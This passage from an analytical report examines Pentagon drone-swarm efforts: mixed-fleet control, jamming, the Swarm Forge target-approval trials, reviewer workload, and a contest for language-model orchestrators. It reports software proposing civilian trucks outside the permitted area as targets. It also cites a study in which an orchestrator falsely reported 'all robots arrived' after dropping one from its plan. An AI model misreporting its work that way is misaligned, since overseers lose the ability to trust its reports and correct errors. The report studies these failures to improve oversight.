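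The simplest rule is that each unit obeys one controller at a time. Control can pass between controllers the way a square passes between two swarms, except that the unit confirms to both controllers which one it will obey. Control, like a claim on a square, should expire unless renewed, and the unit should then follow a safe default. Otherwise, if a manufacturer's technician were checking an aircraft and the technician's laptop crashed before releasing it, nobody could use the aircraft, even if a swarm coordinator needed it.

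Some commands need to bypass the rule. Anybody nearby should be able to stop a boat that is about to hit someone, even if they aren't in charge of it. But if every unit obeyed every stop command, an opponent who learned the format could halt the whole fleet, so the command needs a digital signature or a physical switch that works only at close range. "Stop" also has to mean something different for each type of vehicle. A boat can cut its engine and a quadcopter can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it can at best circle.

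Collision avoidance usually overrides orders from any controller, but the June accident suggests that even this rule should have exceptions. A boat under tow needs a separate mode in which nothing can engage the engine.

### Two makers, one map

In the AMASS example, both aircraft had to describe the moving boat in the same way. One solution is a translator between each pair of vehicle types. With 12 types there are 66 pairs, and a thirteenth type would require 12 more translators. If each type instead has a translator to a common format, 12 translators are enough and a new type needs only one. But a common format covers only what its designers thought of. If it has no field for how certain a sighting is, makers will either leave that out or add private fields that other makers' software cannot read.

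Even with agreed fields, the same number can mean different things. Some aircraft report their height above sea level and others their height above the ground. An aircraft 150 metres above the sea, over a headland 120 metres high, is 30 metres above the ground. If the coordinator reads 150 as the height above ground, it will not detect that the aircraft has broken the commander's 50-metre minimum. Similarly, where magnetic north and true north differ by 11 degrees, a unit that confuses them will be almost two kilometres off course after travelling ten.

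Units need synchronised clocks because the things they observe keep moving. Suppose two aircraft see the same motorboat, travelling at ten metres a second, but their clocks are five seconds apart. Each reports the boat's position when its own clock reads noon, so the two positions differ by 50 metres. If the software merges only sightings within 30 metres of each other, the commander will see two motorboats and may send a second aircraft after one that does not exist. Widening the limit to 100 metres would prevent this error, but it could also merge two real boats into one.

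If the commander enlarges the forbidden zone around the airfield, each unit also has to report which map version it is using. Otherwise, a swarm that missed the update may fly through the new part of the zone.

Software updates make testing harder. If each of the 12 types can run either an old or a new version, there are 4,096 possible combinations, too many to try at sea. The Pentagon could freeze all versions before an operation, but known faults would remain. It could also require every new version to work with the previous one, but that would limit what the makers can improve. According to The Wall Street Journal's sources, the military repeatedly changed the software on the BlackSea boats, which added to costs and caused setbacks.

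The Defense Innovation Unit has since said, in one undated call for boats that carry drones, that it will favour bids that demonstrate several drone types from different manufacturers. That gives companies a reason to test together before the Pentagon buys anything. The 2026 orchestrator contest also dealt with getting different manufacturers' vehicles to work together, but in much larger numbers.

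### Links for 400 units

A shared language helps only if the messages arrive. In the AMASS example, 400 units formed 20 swarms of 20, and the swarms formed five groups of four. If every unit had to exchange messages with every other, the network would need 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 links. The nested arrangement needs far fewer:

- Within swarms: 20 swarms × 190 pairs = 3,800
- Between swarms in the same group: 5 groups × 6 pairs = 30
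- Between groups: 10 pairs

The total is 3,840, about a twentieth as many. Only 40 of these links connect one swarm to another, so losing a few of them could isolate a swarm or a whole group. Adding a spare for each of the 40 would bring the total to 3,880, an increase of about 1 per cent.

Counting links understates the problem because nearby radios share the same airwaves. When one unit transmits, others nearby have to stay silent on that frequency or they will interfere. If all 400 units broadcast a position report the size of a text message ten times a second on one channel, it has to carry about 4.5 million bits a second. A single swarm produces a twentieth of that, and swarms that are far enough apart can use the same frequency at the same time.

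Piyush Gupta and P. R. Kumar worked out in 2000 how such sharing limits a large network. In their model, n fixed radios sit at random places in an area, and each sends messages to another radio chosen at random, with others relaying them on the way. The rate that each radio can achieve then shrinks roughly in proportion to

1 / √(n log n)

The reason is that lowering the radios' power lets more of them transmit at once but also shortens their range, so each message needs more hops, and every hop uses airtime. With 20 times as many radios in the same area, each hop is about four and a half times shorter, so a message needs about four and a half times as many hops. The logarithm reduces each unit's share slightly further, because the radios need some extra range to bridge random gaps. Going from 20 units to 400 would cut each unit's share to about a sixth. That figure is only a rough guide,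 because the formula describes a trend in large networks, but adding relays evidently cannot solve the problem.

The result depends heavily on which units communicate with each other. If most messages go to near neighbours, they need only a hop or two however large the network becomes, and each unit's share need not fall much. This is a strong argument for nesting, which keeps position reports inside the swarm. Moving units can also carry a message and deliver it when they come close to its destination, an option Matthias Grossglauser and David Tse analysed soon afterwards. This saves airtime but can take many minutes, so it would suit a record of searched squares but be useless for a collision warning.

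### Jamming and standing orders

A jammer transmits noise on a radio's frequencies so that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. Whether it succeeds depends largely on how strong the noise is relative to the signal at the receiver. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a signal from a neighbour 500 metres away arrives 1,600 times stronger than one from an identical transmitter 20 kilometres away. Jamming will therefore often cut the long link to the commander but not the short links inside a swarm, leaving the units able to coordinate with one another but unable to consult a human.

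Radios can respond to jamming by changing frequency rapidly, aiming their signals in narrow beams or sending messages by another route. ORIENT was meant to provide alternative routes, but no results from tests under jamming appear to be public.

Satellite navigation is even easier to disrupt, because its signals are very faint when they reach the ground. Many units also set their clocks by these signals, so the same jammer can make their clocks wrong. If an aircraft loses the signals and its position error grows by one metre per second, it will be 600 metres off after ten minutes. It may then search its neighbour's square while reporting that it has finished its own.

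A unit that stops receiving messages cannot easily tell whether the cause is a jammer, a cliff or its own broken radio. It needs standing instructions that work in all three cases. For the coastal search, they might be:

| Time without contact | What the unit does |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | Carries on as normal |
| 10 seconds to 5 minutes | Finishes its square and stores any sightings |
| More than 5 minutes | Goes to an agreed meeting point and tries to pass on its reports |
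| Any time, once the battery reaches its reserve | Returns home at a height assigned in advance |

The last rule assigns heights because a jammer could send a group's 60 aircraft home at about the same time, and they might block one another, as OFFSET's drones did.

In a mixed fleet, each maker may have built in a different response to losing contact. One type of aircraft might return to its launch point, another might circle, and a boat might stop. Each response is reasonable alone, but together they could leave aircraft crossing a circling swarm and boats drifting in the path of others, with nobody able to correct them. The shared software therefore has to set these instructions before launch, and somebody has to check that each type of vehicle follows them when it loses contact.

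Permissions must also expire. Suppose the commander approves a descent to look at an orange object, but jamming delays the message for 20 minutes. If the object drifts at one metre a second, it will be 1.2 kilometres away by then, and a swimmer or a different boat may be in its old place. The approval should include an expiry time and a description of what the commander saw, so that the aircraft can reject it if the time has passed or the scene no longer matches the description.

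## Swarm Forge: live trials and the approval of targets

In January 2026 one operator at Camp Blanding, a National Guard base in Florida, sent three armed drones against a column of inflatable tanks. This was an early trial for Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project to develop swarms of small drones and get them to military units quickly. Replicator's accidents at sea had mostly involved steering and communication. In Swarm Forge, people also have to judge what the software has found before a drone acts on it, and with several hundred drones that could easily be too much for one person.

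### Three drones and perhaps a leader

DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) draws on a Pentagon video and an unnamed defence official. The official said a single operator commanded three different types of first-person-view drone, which are small aircraft that pilots normally fly by watching live video from an onboard camera. The three shared a communication system and struck at nearly the same time. But DefenseScoop describes four drones in the video, one of which acted as a "leader" and guided the other three.

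The official account gives the date as 8 January. Auterion, whose software apparently ran the swarm, gives 13 January in a press release summarised in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). One of the dates may be wrong, or the accounts may describe two different flights. Two flights would also explain why the summary of Auterion's release describes three drones and no leader.

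The company says the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while the software did the rest, including keeping the drones in formation and preventing collisions. That puts a human in the loop, but one person can't approve three nearly simultaneous strikes at the last second, so the approvals must have come earlier, either one by one or all together. Neither account gives the time between approval and strike, which would matter much more on a busy road than it did among inflatable tanks on a closed range.

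If the three drones changed course because of what the leader sent them, they were a swarm in the ordinary sense, though not under Bates and Quick's strict definition. When DefenseScoop asked whether the drones had used AI, the official did not specify. Auterion called the setting "contested" and "operationally realistic", but neither account mentions jamming, and a row of inflatable tanks does little to test whether software can distinguish targets from other objects.

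Nathan Ecelbarger of the U.S. National Drone Association, which helped run the event, told DefenseScoop that higher levels of command might one day face swarms of hundreds or more. He said that how to handle them "won't be solved on paper or powerpoint". He is probably right about tactics, but some of the workload is easy to estimate on paper.

### What the Pentagon asked companies for

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) invited proposals on 16 March. Its *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026) says the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use cheap robots in large, coordinated numbers. Companies had a month to submit a five-page paper, and CDAO would invite the best to a trial called a Crucible, which it plans to hold every quarter. The trials are supposed to produce "swarm packages" of aircraft, software, interfaces and tactics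 that are ready to move to operational units in 90 days or less.

Each entrant had to fly at least four small drones at once, far fewer than the 103 Perdix drones flown together in 2016. CDAO made the test harder by requiring drones from several makers; different models from a single company did not count as a heterogeneous swarm. This was a sensible condition after Replicator's difficulties with mixed fleets. Making four unfamiliar drones cooperate may be harder than flying 50 copies of a company's own drone.

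DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* also reports that control had to be decentralised, so that losing one system would not stop the others, and that the drones had to navigate and communicate despite jamming. They needed target-recognition software with settings that operators could change during a mission.

In its solicitation, CDAO asks for both "minimal operator intervention" in controlling the swarm and "meaningful human command". This could mean that a person approves every target while the swarm handles the flying, or that a person sets the mission and its limits and the swarm does everything else. The second reading better fits CDAO's request for "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions, from surveillance to locating and attacking a target. DefenseScoop describes the two phrases as "human-in-the-loop" requirements, but on the second reading the human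 would only be "on the loop" once the mission had begun, supervising the swarm rather than approving each target. Either arrangement would have to comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

Jamming makes the first reading harder to carry out, because units cut off from command have to hold back or rely on earlier permissions. The more jamming a commander expects, the earlier and broader those permissions have to be. "Meaningful human command" could then mean only a decision someone made before the drones had found anything.

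DefenseScoop also notes that the solicitation cites the lack of doctrine as a problem but doesn't explain how Swarm Forge will supply it. Doctrine would have to settle mundane matters, such as how many decisions one person may make per hour and what a drone does when nobody answers.

### The June Crucible

The second Crucible was scheduled for 22 to 26 June, again at Camp Blanding. Shortly beforehand, Jamison (2026) reported in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that CDAO had chosen 25 companies from 133 submissions. Some would demonstrate their systems and others would only watch, but all were to receive contracts for further work. The list included Anduril and Auterion but not L3Harris or Swarm Aero, both of which, like Anduril, had won contracts for Replicator's coordination software.

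The main public account of the trial is Katrina Manson's, published by Bloomberg in August. It puts the number of selected entrants at 27, two more than Jamison does, perhaps because CDAO added some later. The trial combined mixed fleets, jamming and target recognition, and no company could do everything, which supports the decision to buy from several makers. But if one company's program recognises objects, another's assigns the drones and a third's displays the results, somebody has to check that a limit entered in one program also applies in the others.

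Some drones in the trial proposed civilian pickup trucks outside the set area as targets. Commanders rejected these proposals, catching mistakes that the software had missed. The drones had misidentified the trucks and had also looked for targets where they weren't allowed to, and software should be able to catch the second mistake by itself. It would help to know how many proposals the commanders received, how long they had for each one, and whether they approved any that they should have rejected.

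The companies' own accounts are more positive. Lockheed Martin (2026) claims that its software successfully showed offensive and defensive abilities at the June event, but does not mention how many drones it flew or what went wrong. Another Crucible was due in September, but no results appear to be public.

### Demonstrations with about 20 units

Auterion had flown larger swarms before Camp Blanding. In November 2025, its Nemyx software ran a swarm of 20 small quadcopters during an Army exercise in Hawaii. The following month in Munich, it combined ten aircraft from three makers, including two fixed-wing surveillance aircraft. Lorenz Meier, the company's chief executive, claimed that the software "scales significantly beyond current tests" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*). Auterion has also operated two swarms of 11 at the same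 time. Meier told the journalist John Biggs that the company had shown 22 systems with the Marine Corps, which may be these same two swarms.

Flying two swarms at once is a small step towards a swarm of swarms, but nothing published shows that the two exchanged tasks. If each did only its own job, they were no more connected than the two OFFSET swarms that divided a mock town between them.

In a separate trial at an Army event called T-REX, Lockheed Martin used a swarm for defence. The drones formed a barrier in the air in front of an opposing swarm and adjusted it as the opponents moved. According to the company, one operator managed the swarm, and the barrier held when two drones temporarily lost contact.

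| | Camp Blanding, January 2026 | Crucible, June 2026 | Auterion, Hawaii | Auterion, Munich | Auterion, two swarms | Lockheed Martin, T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units active at once | Three armed, plus a leader by one account | At least four required per demonstration; actual numbers not published | 20 (company claim) | 10 (company claim) | 22, in two swarms of 11 (company claim) | Not published |
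| Simulated units | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| People needed | One operator; support staff not counted | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | One operator (company claim); support staff not counted |
| Levels of command | Operator, swarm; possibly a lead drone between them | Not published | Operator, swarm | Not published | Two swarms; what was above them not published | Operator, swarm |
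| Jamming | None reported | Required by the solicitation; results not published | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported; two drones lost contact |
| Human interventions | Operator authorised strikes (company claim) | Some proposed targets rejected; total not published | Operator marked vehicles; total not published | Not published | Not published | Operator could switch on interception; total not published |

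Meier may well be right that his software could connect hundreds of units, especially if they are nested like those in the coastal search, but it is harder to reduce the number of things people have to check.

In Hawaii, a person chose the objects for the drones to act on. A screenshot in Rozouvan's article shows an operator marking four vehicles. The operator had presumably looked at all four, and could mark more only as fast as a person can point. At the June Crucible, some drones suggested objects themselves and people responded. When software makes the suggestions, their number depends on how many units are looking and how often those units are wrong.

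### Why software proposes the wrong object

A recognition program learns from labelled pictures, then scores each new object by how closely it resembles the type it was trained to find. It may confuse a buoy with a life jacket because both are orange, or miss a boat lying on its side because all the boats in its training pictures were upright. Even when the program identifies the type correctly, it often cannot determine from a picture whose object it is or what it is for. Soldiers and farmers both drive pickup trucks, for example, so a program that recognises every truck correctly could still propose a farmer's truck as a target.

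A geofence usually limits where a unit may fly, but the unit's camera can see well beyond the boundary. To tell whether an object is inside the permitted area, the software has to calculate the object's position from the unit's position, height and camera direction. If the direction is wrong by three degrees, an object a kilometre away will appear about 50 metres from its true place. The published details do not show whether an error of this kind led the software to propose the pickup trucks. It may instead have proposed them because nobody had programmed the limit into the part that makes proposals.

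Even a small error rate produces many false alarms in a large swarm. Suppose 300 units are looking for one missing fishing boat, and each examines 100 floating objects every ten minutes, or 30,000 in total. If the software wrongly flags one object in a hundred, it sends a person about 300 false sightings in that time and at most one real one. Almost all the sightings that person has to check are false, even though the software is right about 99 per cent of the objects.

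CDAO wants operators to be able to adjust confidence thresholds, the scores above which the software reports an object, during a mission. A higher threshold makes the software stricter and might cut the false sightings to one object in a thousand, or 30 every ten minutes. But the missing boat may be half under water and look less like a boat than most of the driftwood does, and then the stricter software will never report it. Raising the threshold is tempting for overloaded reviewers because they immediately see fewer reports. Somebody other than the reviewers should have to agree to such a change, and the system should record it.

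### Thirty requests a minute

Suppose a person has to review every sighting before a unit may descend for a closer look, and takes 20 seconds to examine the picture, check the map and decide. One reviewer can then clear three items a minute. If each unit raises one item every ten minutes, the work grows like this:

| Units | Items a minute | Review time needed each minute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 8 seconds |
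| 22 | 2.2 | 44 seconds |
| 30 | 3 | 60 seconds |
| 300 | 30 | 600 seconds |

A reviewer would be idle most of the time with four units, the minimum at the Crucible, and could still manage Auterion's 22. One person can handle at most 30 units, slightly more than the largest of these demonstrations used, so a team could run successful trials with about 20 and never overload its reviewer.

In practice the trouble starts before 30, because sightings do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

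W = a / (c × (c − a))

Here a is the number of items that arrive each minute and c is the number the reviewer can clear. With 20 units, a is 2 and c is 3, so the average wait is two thirds of a minute. With 27 units it is three minutes, and with 29 it is nearly ten. The last two units add little work, but they use up most of the spare time the reviewer needs to catch up after a busy spell.

With 300 units, a single reviewer would fall behind by 27 items every minute. After ten minutes, 270 items would be waiting, and the last would not be reviewed for another hour and a half.

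Ten reviewers can clear 30 items a minute, which is just enough to keep up if all ten are always busy. But in quiet minutes some have nothing to do, and they can't save that time for the next burst, so the queue would grow. On the same assumptions as before, an average of more than 40 items would be waiting after an hour.

An eleventh reviewer would cut the average wait to about 14 seconds, and a twelfth would cut it to less than five. This only works if all 12 take items from one shared queue. If each instead looks after 25 particular units, the average wait is 100 seconds, because one reviewer can have a backlog while another has nothing to do. But a reviewer who stays with the same 25 units gets to know that stretch of water and may remember that an orange object by the pier is a buoy.

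Twelve people for 300 units is still a great improvement on a separate crew for every drone, though it is a long way from one operator. Each of the 12 would spend about 50 minutes of every hour making decisions, so they would need others to relieve them, and the OFFSET measurements suggest that the work is hardest when something goes wrong. The calculation also makes too little allowance for bursts of reports. If a fishing fleet leaves harbour at dawn, dozens of units may report it within the same minute.

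All these numbers assume one item per unit every ten minutes and 20 seconds per decision. Measurements from Swarm Forge could replace these assumptions, since every Crucible must produce both figures, but none are public.

### Shorter queues and weaker checks

The safest way to reduce the reviewers' work is to let the swarm take harmless actions without approval. In the coastal search, for example, it can send a second aircraft to take another look from a safe height. If that resolves 25 of the 30 items each minute, three reviewers can handle the remaining five with an average wait of less than five seconds. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions are harmless, and a second look that is harmless over open water may be dangerous next to a helicopter.

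Grouping reports of the same object also helps. If three units report one boat, the software can show the reviewer a single item with three pictures, which is quicker and more informative. Grouping different objects is much riskier. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a cluster of ten boats has an average of two seconds for each and may look properly at only one. Approving the cluster would then let an aircraft descend over a boat that nobody had checked, perhaps one with swimmers around it.

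Lockheed Martin's defensive swarm depends on a decision of this kind. When the operator switches modes, the drones can intercept individual opponents, so a single action seems to authorize several interceptions. This is easier to defend when everything in the approaching group is an uncrewed aircraft and there is no time to consider each one, but it would be hard to justify for a group of vehicles on a road, where one may belong to someone just passing by.

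Another option is to rank the items so that people see the most important first. But if one reviewer can clear only three of every 30 items, the other 27 wait until they expire, and the ranking program has in effect rejected them. CDAO's solicitation allowed AI tools to help assess the companies' proposals, with humans making the final decisions, but people could still read all 133 proposals. Nobody could read 1,800 sightings an hour, so a program that gave half-submerged boats a low score would hide them from everyone.

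A partial remedy is to take one in ten of the reviewer's items, or 18 an hour, at random from the bottom of the list. If 5 per cent of the low-ranked items should have been ranked higher, the reviewer would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one in the first hour. This would give an early warning that the ranking was faulty, though it would not rescue any particular boat.

Searching a smaller area produces fewer sightings to review. If objects are spread evenly, cutting the area by two thirds cuts sightings by two thirds. Software should also discard anything outside the set area before a person sees it, which would have spared the commanders at Camp Blanding the pickup trucks. It needs a margin for error near the boundary, because an object's calculated position may be 50 metres off. However, the missing boat may drift out of a smaller area, and a boundary can make people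 careless about what is inside it. A commander may approve an area because it is empty, and a family may sail into it half an hour later, so the reviewer still has to judge any boat found there.

All of these measures also change what reviewers expect to see. Someone who has rejected 300 false sightings in a row will be inclined to reject the next sighting too, even if it is the missing boat. Good filtering creates the opposite risk, because a tired reviewer may start approving every proposal if 95 of every 100 are correct. If ten wrong proposals still arrive each minute and reviewers catch 99 per cent of them, six will get through every hour. Each of those causes a short detour in a search but could kill someone in an attack.

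Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of bags so that supervisors can see how often staff find them. A Crucible could insert false sightings in the same way, to measure whether reviewers' judgment gets worse as the queue lengthens. This would add slightly to the reviewers' work, but without such a test, a team that approves every target in two seconds looks more efficient than one that takes 20.

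The software also needs a rule for requests that nobody has had time to answer. If the request is for a descent towards people, or any use of force, the software has to treat the lack of an answer as a refusal. The request should expire, and the unit should keep its distance or send a new picture. With too few reviewers, this would leave many units waiting, and commanders would be under pressure to let the software proceed by default. They could instead fly fewer units.

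## The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator: commanding mixed fleets in plain language

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet by speaking or typing. Commanders at the June Crucible had to catch the software's mistakes about pickup trucks, and people who give orders in plain language also have to notice when the software misinterprets those orders.

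### The contest

DIU runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* calls it the Orchestrator Prize Challenge, while the Pentagon now calls it the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO) Challenge. Both names refer to the same contest, since the Pentagon also dates the AVO Challenge's launch to 13 January.

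The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) gave companies 12 days to apply, and those it chose had to be ready for testing within ten days of being notified, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). DIU divided the work into "sprints"; no company can join after the first, and any that fails one is out. Manson (2026), in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, reports five phases over six months, starting with software alone and moving on to real vehicles. The later phases include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", so the Pentagon evidently wants software that does more than translate commands.

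Breaking Defense quotes two sample orders from the guidance to companies. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a geometric instruction to form a diagonal line in which each vehicle is behind and to the left of the one ahead. The other tells units to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", which requires the software to decide what counts as a threat.

NextGen Defense adds that DIU wants only software, which must work with existing vehicles with little modification. The software must also keep working when the link to the operator is intermittent, and may eventually have to work without the cloud. The display must show operators realistically which units they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". Such a display would have helped OFFSET's commanders, who sometimes worked from positions that were half a minute old.

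On 19 November the Pentagon announced progress on the orchestrator, which it described as software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet. The announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), does not give the number of vehicles, and the Pentagon will publish the results only when the contest ends. Ten months after the launch of a six-month contest, the public still doesn't know which companies remain, how much prize money DIU has paid, how many vehicles one person has directed, how often the software misinterpreted an order, or whether anyone jammed the links.

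### Who entered, and with what limits

Most of what is known about the entrants comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Only a handful of companies got into the contest. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered together, and Manson expected them to work on the entire project. She reports no limits on their role, although their owner, Elon Musk, signed an open letter in 2015 that warned against autonomous weapons. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google also got in, but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review.

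Two other successful bids, one led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition, named OpenAI as a partner. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the bids included the company's open-source technology and that OpenAI would ensure any use followed its policies. Open-source models would suit a system that has to run without the cloud. But a contractor running such a model on its own computers can also change it, and OpenAI might not find out.

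Anthropic applied too, but DIU did not select it, and Bloomberg could not establish why. The company proposed using its Claude model to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, but not to choose targets or make weapons decisions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. A person familiar with the bid said Anthropic did not think this crossed its red line against fully autonomous weapons, because a human could still monitor the system and stop it, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over its red lines at the time, and in late February Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with the company.

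Some defence officials told Manson that generative AI should only translate orders and never control the drones' behaviour. That distinction is less clear than it sounds, because translating an order requires deciding what it means.

### From a sentence to tasks

The contestants have not published their designs. A plausible orchestrator, similar to several research systems, would work in seven steps:

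1. Speech recognition turns a spoken order into text.
2. A language model turns the text into a structured goal, which is a form with fixed fields such as area, task, end time and limits. It asks the operator about fields it cannot fill.
3. A planner works out how many units the goal needs and what each should do.
4. A checker compares the plan with the limits, for example by measuring whether any route enters a forbidden zone.
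5. The operator sees the plan in words and on a map, then confirms or corrects it.
6. Translators convert each task into commands that each maker's units accept.
7. The units report back, and the orchestrator compares their reports with the structured goal.

AI Spectrum India reports that DIU's requirements include a universal command format, "platform playbooks" of available actions, and logs for later review. DIU's own announcement mentions none of these, but they would fit this design well.

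Only the second step needs a language model. Ordinary software can do most of the rest, and is easier to test. *SkySim* (2026), a simulator for drone swarms, uses the model for more of the work. The model receives every drone's current position and writes a new position for each. With three drones, as in one of the paper's examples, that means writing nine numbers. With 400 it would mean 1,200, and a single wrong one could send a drone towards another unless other software caught the error. A structured goal stays about the same length however many units carry it out.

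### One order for one night

At nine in the evening, a commander tells the orchestrator, "Watch the harbour until dawn and keep clear of the hospital." The harbour is two kilometres long and one wide, with the hospital on its shore, and sunrise is at six. Each drone can spend 70 minutes over the harbour before it must return to recharge. A sergeant given this order would understand it immediately but would still have questions.

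| Words | Possible meanings | What the orchestrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Watch" | Keep every part in view, or look at each part now and then | Ask |
| "The harbour" | The water alone, or the quays and the sea approach too | Show a boundary on the map |
| "Until dawn" | Until first light, or until sunrise | Assume the later time and mention it |
| "Keep clear" | Stay out of the airspace, make no noise, or point no cameras at the building | Ask |
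| Nothing about reports | Report every vessel, or only unusual ones | Ask |

The meaning of "watch" makes the biggest difference. Suppose eight drones can keep the whole harbour in view, while two can pass over every part once every 20 minutes. Covering the nine hours takes eight shifts, so continuous watching needs 64 flights and the patrol only 16. But a motorboat doing ten metres a second crosses the length of the harbour in 3 minutes 20 seconds, and could easily do so unseen between two passes. A better language model would not resolve the ambiguity, because the right choice depends on why the commander wants the harbour watched.

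The ambiguity of "dawn" matters less. If the commander meant first light, about an hour before sunrise, seven shifts would be enough, and planning for sunrise would waste eight flights.

The two halves of the order also conflict. If "keep clear" means 500 metres, the forbidden zone is a semicircle of about 0.4 square kilometres, or a fifth of the harbour. The orchestrator could leave the zone unwatched, point a zoom camera at it from outside, or send a boat. The camera and the boat are both fine if the commander is worried about ambulance helicopters, but the camera may not be if the worry is patients' privacy. The software therefore has to ask the commander what the limit is for, or at least offer the three options.

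The limit should also apply on the way there and back. A drone that loses contact may fly straight home over the hospital, so every unit needs the zone and a safe route home stored in memory before takeoff.

An orchestrator that asked the commander about everything would be slower than a menu. It could ask only when the possible meanings lead to different plans and a wrong guess would do real harm. For this order, it would ask how closely to watch, what to do near the hospital, and which vessels to report, so that the commander isn't woken for every fishing boat.

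The confirmation could then state that eight drones will keep the rest of the harbour in view until 06:00, that one boat will cover the water by the hospital, and that no aircraft will come within 500 metres of the building. Ordinary code should write the confirmation from the finished plan. If the language model wrote it from the commander's words, the confirmation could match the order perfectly even if the plan did not.

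At two in the morning the commander adds, "Send everything to the north pier." Taken literally, this order ends the watch and might also cancel the hospital limit. The orchestrator should list what the order would interrupt before carrying it out. Limits should stay in force until someone explicitly cancels them, and a new swarm that arrives at three must receive them too.

### Twenty robots and a false "all arrived"

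Researchers have tested language models on similar orders, though with far smaller fleets than the Pentagon has in mind. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) gave models 44 orders, five times each, and checked the resulting plans. Five models running on a local computer produced acceptable plans 70 to 87 per cent of the time. Models run by outside providers did better, reaching up to 95 per cent, but an orchestrator without cloud access would have to rely on local models. Requiring a fixed answer format did not reliably help, and one local model's score fell from 87 per cent to 19 per cent when it was used.

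Some of the checks were also lenient. In one test, the checker confirmed that the right robots had destinations, but not that they matched the ones in the order.

No robots moved in that test, but the team also ran separate missions with 20 simulated robots. In three of 13 runs, the plan sent an extra robot to collect a load that another was already collecting. In another session, the operator asked for a column, but the plan lined the robots up side by side. That plan passed the format check, and the robots carried it out. DIU's first sample order is for a formation, and formation errors were also the largest group of failures when the local models answered the 44 test orders, accounting for 82 of 259.

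The third mistake is the most worrying for a commander. The software reported that all robots had arrived while one was still at its starting point. It had dropped that robot from its list during replanning and then checked only the robots that remained. In the harbour, the equivalent would be a report that all drones are on station when the plan no longer includes the one meant to be over the entrance. To prevent this, the orchestrator has to compare reports with the original order, not just the latest plan.

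All 18 simulated missions that Tuzov and colleagues selected for analysis succeeded. Two of them replaced runs that had stalled before the team added a rule against sending two robots for one load. The rule probably helped, but other parts of the software varied too.

### What a formal checker adds

A formal checker compares a plan with rules written in a precise logical language. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, use one that can express order and time. In their example, two trucks have to reach their destinations within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart, and then a robot arm has to unload them. One rule is:

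always (unloading of truck 1 has begun → truck 1 has arrived)

The arrow means "only if". The language model's first plan started the driving and the unloading together. At that moment the left side of the rule is true and the right side is false, so the checker rejects the plan without simulating any movement. It then returns the broken rule to the model, which generates another plan.

The corrected plan has another fault. The trucks drive along the two diagonals of a ten-metre square at one metre a second, so they meet in the middle after about seven seconds. This fault appears only when other software calculates their actual movements, and the system sends that result back to the model as well. Delaying one truck by a second and a half would fix the problem, leaving the trucks just over a metre apart at their closest. The delayed truck would arrive after 15.6 seconds.

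With GPT-5 and both kinds of feedback, the system carried out 87.9 per cent of missions across seven scenarios. But the language model writes both the plan and the rules used to check it. If it takes "watch" to mean an occasional patrol, both will specify one, and the checker will find no contradiction. A person should write the most important limits, and the operator still has to confirm the goal.

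*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* gives a rough idea of the gain. Its system, from Peking University and others, uses formal rules to order the tasks, a language model to fill in the steps, and a separate program to assign robots. In simulated emergencies at a chemical plant, it completed 96 per cent of tasks. The best rival system completed 76 per cent, and systems in which language models did all the planning stayed below 26 per cent. The rivals differed in several ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the formal rules. Removing human checks cut the number of finished tasks from about 98 to 57.

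In one 11-minute simulation, a single operator supervised 40 robots and made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds. At the same rate per robot, a fleet of 400 would need more than two inputs a second. The team also tested eight real robots in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. Three operators made about 50 inputs per trial, and the robots completed every task.

| | Orchestrator contest | Peking University, simulation | Peking University, real robots | Tuzov and colleagues |
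|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units active at once | Not published | 40 | 8 | Peak not measured; 9 or 10 moved in each selected run |
| Simulated units | Not published | 40 | None | 20 |
| People needed | One operator is the aim; actual number not published | One operator | Three operators; support staff not counted | Not reported |
| Levels of command | Not published | Operator, five groups, robots | Central planner, three groups with an operator each, robots | Operator, fleet planner, robots |
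| Jamming | Not published | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Human interventions | Not published | 140 inputs in 11 minutes | About 50 inputs per trial | No total reported |

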